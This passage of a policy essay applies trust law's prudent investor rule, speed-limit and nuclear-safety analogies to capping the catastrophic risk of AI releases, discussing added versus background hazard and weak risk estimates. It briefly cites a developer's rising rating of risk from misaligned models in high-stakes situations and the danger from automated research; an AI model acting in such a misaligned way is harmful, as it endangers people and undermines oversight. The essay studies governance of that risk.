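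### Three readings of the prudent investor rule

Trust law gives no probability either, and lawyers could draw different conclusions from that.

One reading is that the prudent investor rule fails for bets that threaten everything. The best support for this reading is a critique unrelated to extinction, Sterk's *Rethinking Trust Law Reform* (2010). Sterk argued that the reforms of the 1990s replaced firm restrictions with vague standards, which gave beneficiaries little protection against trustees who put too much in stocks. According to Jeffrey Cooper's review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Sterk thought this happened because trust companies competed for customers by advertising high returns, while the beneficiaries bore the losses. Sterk also doubted that riskier investments reliably pay more, since investors may underestimate the risk of stocks and overpay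 for them. Sterk proposed "safe harbors", asset allocations that would protect a trustee from liability.

The incentive problem applies fairly well to AI. A developer collects the revenue from a release but bears only a small part of a worldwide loss, so a vague standard leaves it plenty of room to be optimistic about the risk. Sterk's evidence about trustees is weaker, because Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that the banks that bought more stock after the reform were generally not those with the smallest trusts. In a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they describe the reform as a move from avoiding risk to managing it. Cooper also warned that safe harbours written after a crash may suit only the market that has just ended.

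A more generous reading is that the rule, properly applied, already forbids such bets. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff understand it as requiring trustees to minimize the risk that diversification can remove and to match the remaining risk to what the beneficiaries can bear. Suppose an elderly widow's only support is a $400,000 trust, and the trustee puts all of it into a venture with a 99 percent chance of gaining 30 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Even apart from the lack of diversification, the trustee would struggle to defend that choice in court, because the Act requires caution and a level of risk suited to the trust's purpose. The same venture might be acceptable for a young heir with $50 million elsewhere, who would not be ruined by losing the trust. Humanity has no outside wealth to fall back on, so in this respect its position is like the widow's.

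This is a good argument for caution, but it does not produce a ban. The drafters removed the old prohibitions, and their comments in the Maine Legislature's bill describe low risk as suitable for some trusts but not others. A settlor can also authorize almost any risk. Above all, courts judge a trustee against others in a similar position. That works when thousands of trustees manage money for widows under little pressure to gamble. A frontier AI developer's closest equivalents are its rivals, so a standard based on their conduct would loosen whenever they all took more risk.

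The remaining reading, which fits the sources best, is that the rule does not specify how much risk of ruin is too much, so a further standard has to set the limit. The rule still holds, because its argument that gains cancel losses never covered a loss that strikes everything, and the duty of caution remains. But a court cannot determine from the duty of caution alone whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin is acceptable, and every trust already bears some small risk of total loss from events such as nuclear war. The duty of caution is probably enough for judging a trustee who gambles a widow's whole support. For an AI release, where the rule applies only by analogy and customary practice is no guide, regulators would have to set the number.

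### Where to draw the line

Any limit will look arbitrary, since 0.11 percent is hardly worse than 0.09 percent. The same is true of speed limits, and aviation shows that regulators can at least give a limit some basis. For AI, however, different starting points lead to very different limits. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's long survival to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending it in any year. If regulators copied the nuclear commission and allowed AI to add only 0.1 percent to that risk, the limit would be below 1 in 14 million a year. In Jones's model, a total risk of up to 4.9 percent was acceptable in exchange for faster growth. That risk is almost 70,000 times what the limit would allow over ten years. To set a cap, people would still have to settle this disagreement about values, but they would do so before a particular model's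 profits were at stake.

Critics also worry that tiny probabilities could stop planners from choosing anything, because almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster. A cap of zero would have that effect, but a higher cap lets planners ignore far-fetched dangers whose total probability is well below it and compare options by their gains. If every option, including doing nothing, exceeds the cap, planners can use Roy's rule and take the option with the least chance of ruin.

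A single line also gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce risk further. Britain's safety regulator avoids this with two lines. It generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI cap could work the same way, which would fit Jones's conclusion that spending on safety is often worthwhile even when the risk is low enough to accept.

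### When the estimates are weak

A cap limits risk only as well as a regulator can estimate that risk. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The ratings show that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The evaluator METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the danger from automated research. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in their survey's definitions could move individual risks across the 10 percent line.

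Estimates can be wrong even in industries with good data. Commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the rate the US goal allows. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design and the three Fukushima reactors melted down after the same tsunami. But safety calculations tend to miss shared causes like that tsunami.

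Under a cap, doubt about an estimate is usually a reason for more caution. Suppose the cap is 0.1 percent, and evaluators think there is a 90 percent chance that a release carries a risk of 0.01 percent and a 10 percent chance that they have misunderstood the model and the risk is 2 percent. Their best guess is a tenth of the cap, but the decision depends on the average, which is 0.21 percent, so the release fails. To pass, the evaluators would need to cut the chance of a misunderstanding below about 4.5 percent, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better testing.

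It also gives the developer a reason to find optimistic evaluators, so someone independent has to check the estimate. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers models that have passed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

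### Background and added hazard

A developer may say that refusing to release its model would achieve little, because its rivals will release theirs anyway. To test this claim, separate the background hazard, which remains if the developer holds back, from the added hazard, which its release contributes:

added hazard = total hazard with the release − background hazard

In the earlier example, five developers each release a model with a 1 percent chance of worldwide catastrophe, either from unrelated dangers or from one shared flaw. The table shows how much of the total risk the fifth release adds in each case.

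| | Four release, one holds back | All five release | Added by the fifth | Nobody releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated dangers | 3.9% | 4.9% | 0.96 points | 0% |
| One shared danger | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0% |

If the dangers are unrelated, refusal removes almost all of the risk from the fifth model, so the rivals' conduct is no excuse. If the danger is shared, refusal by any one of the five changes nothing while the others proceed, yet together they create a 1 percent risk that would not exist if they all stopped. A cap on added risk alone would therefore allow all five releases.

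AI companies have already moved towards judging the hazard they add. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version replaced that approach, partly because a company that pauses alone may let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. If it relies heavily on the argument when industry-wide risk is high, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In 2025, OpenAI likewise allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to rivals if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie safety to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk.

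The argument also treats the background risk as fixed, although a refusal might change it. In the shared-danger case, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the other four would stop if the fifth did. Holding back would then lower the expected total risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, so the release adds 0.1 percentage points, not zero. A refusal could also raise the risk if a careful developer's withdrawal sent its customers to a reckless one.

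American nuclear regulators consider both a plant's total risk and the risk a change would add when its owner wants to change equipment or procedures. They will normally consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million a year to the chance of core damage. They will consider one that adds up to 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000, and they normally reject anything larger. A comparable AI rule would cap the total risk from all developers, cap what each release may add, and make an exception for a release that lowers the total. Only a body with authority over all the developers could enforce the cap on the total. The EU's Code covers the risks from each company's own models, and neither it nor the two companies' frameworks limits the industry's total risk.
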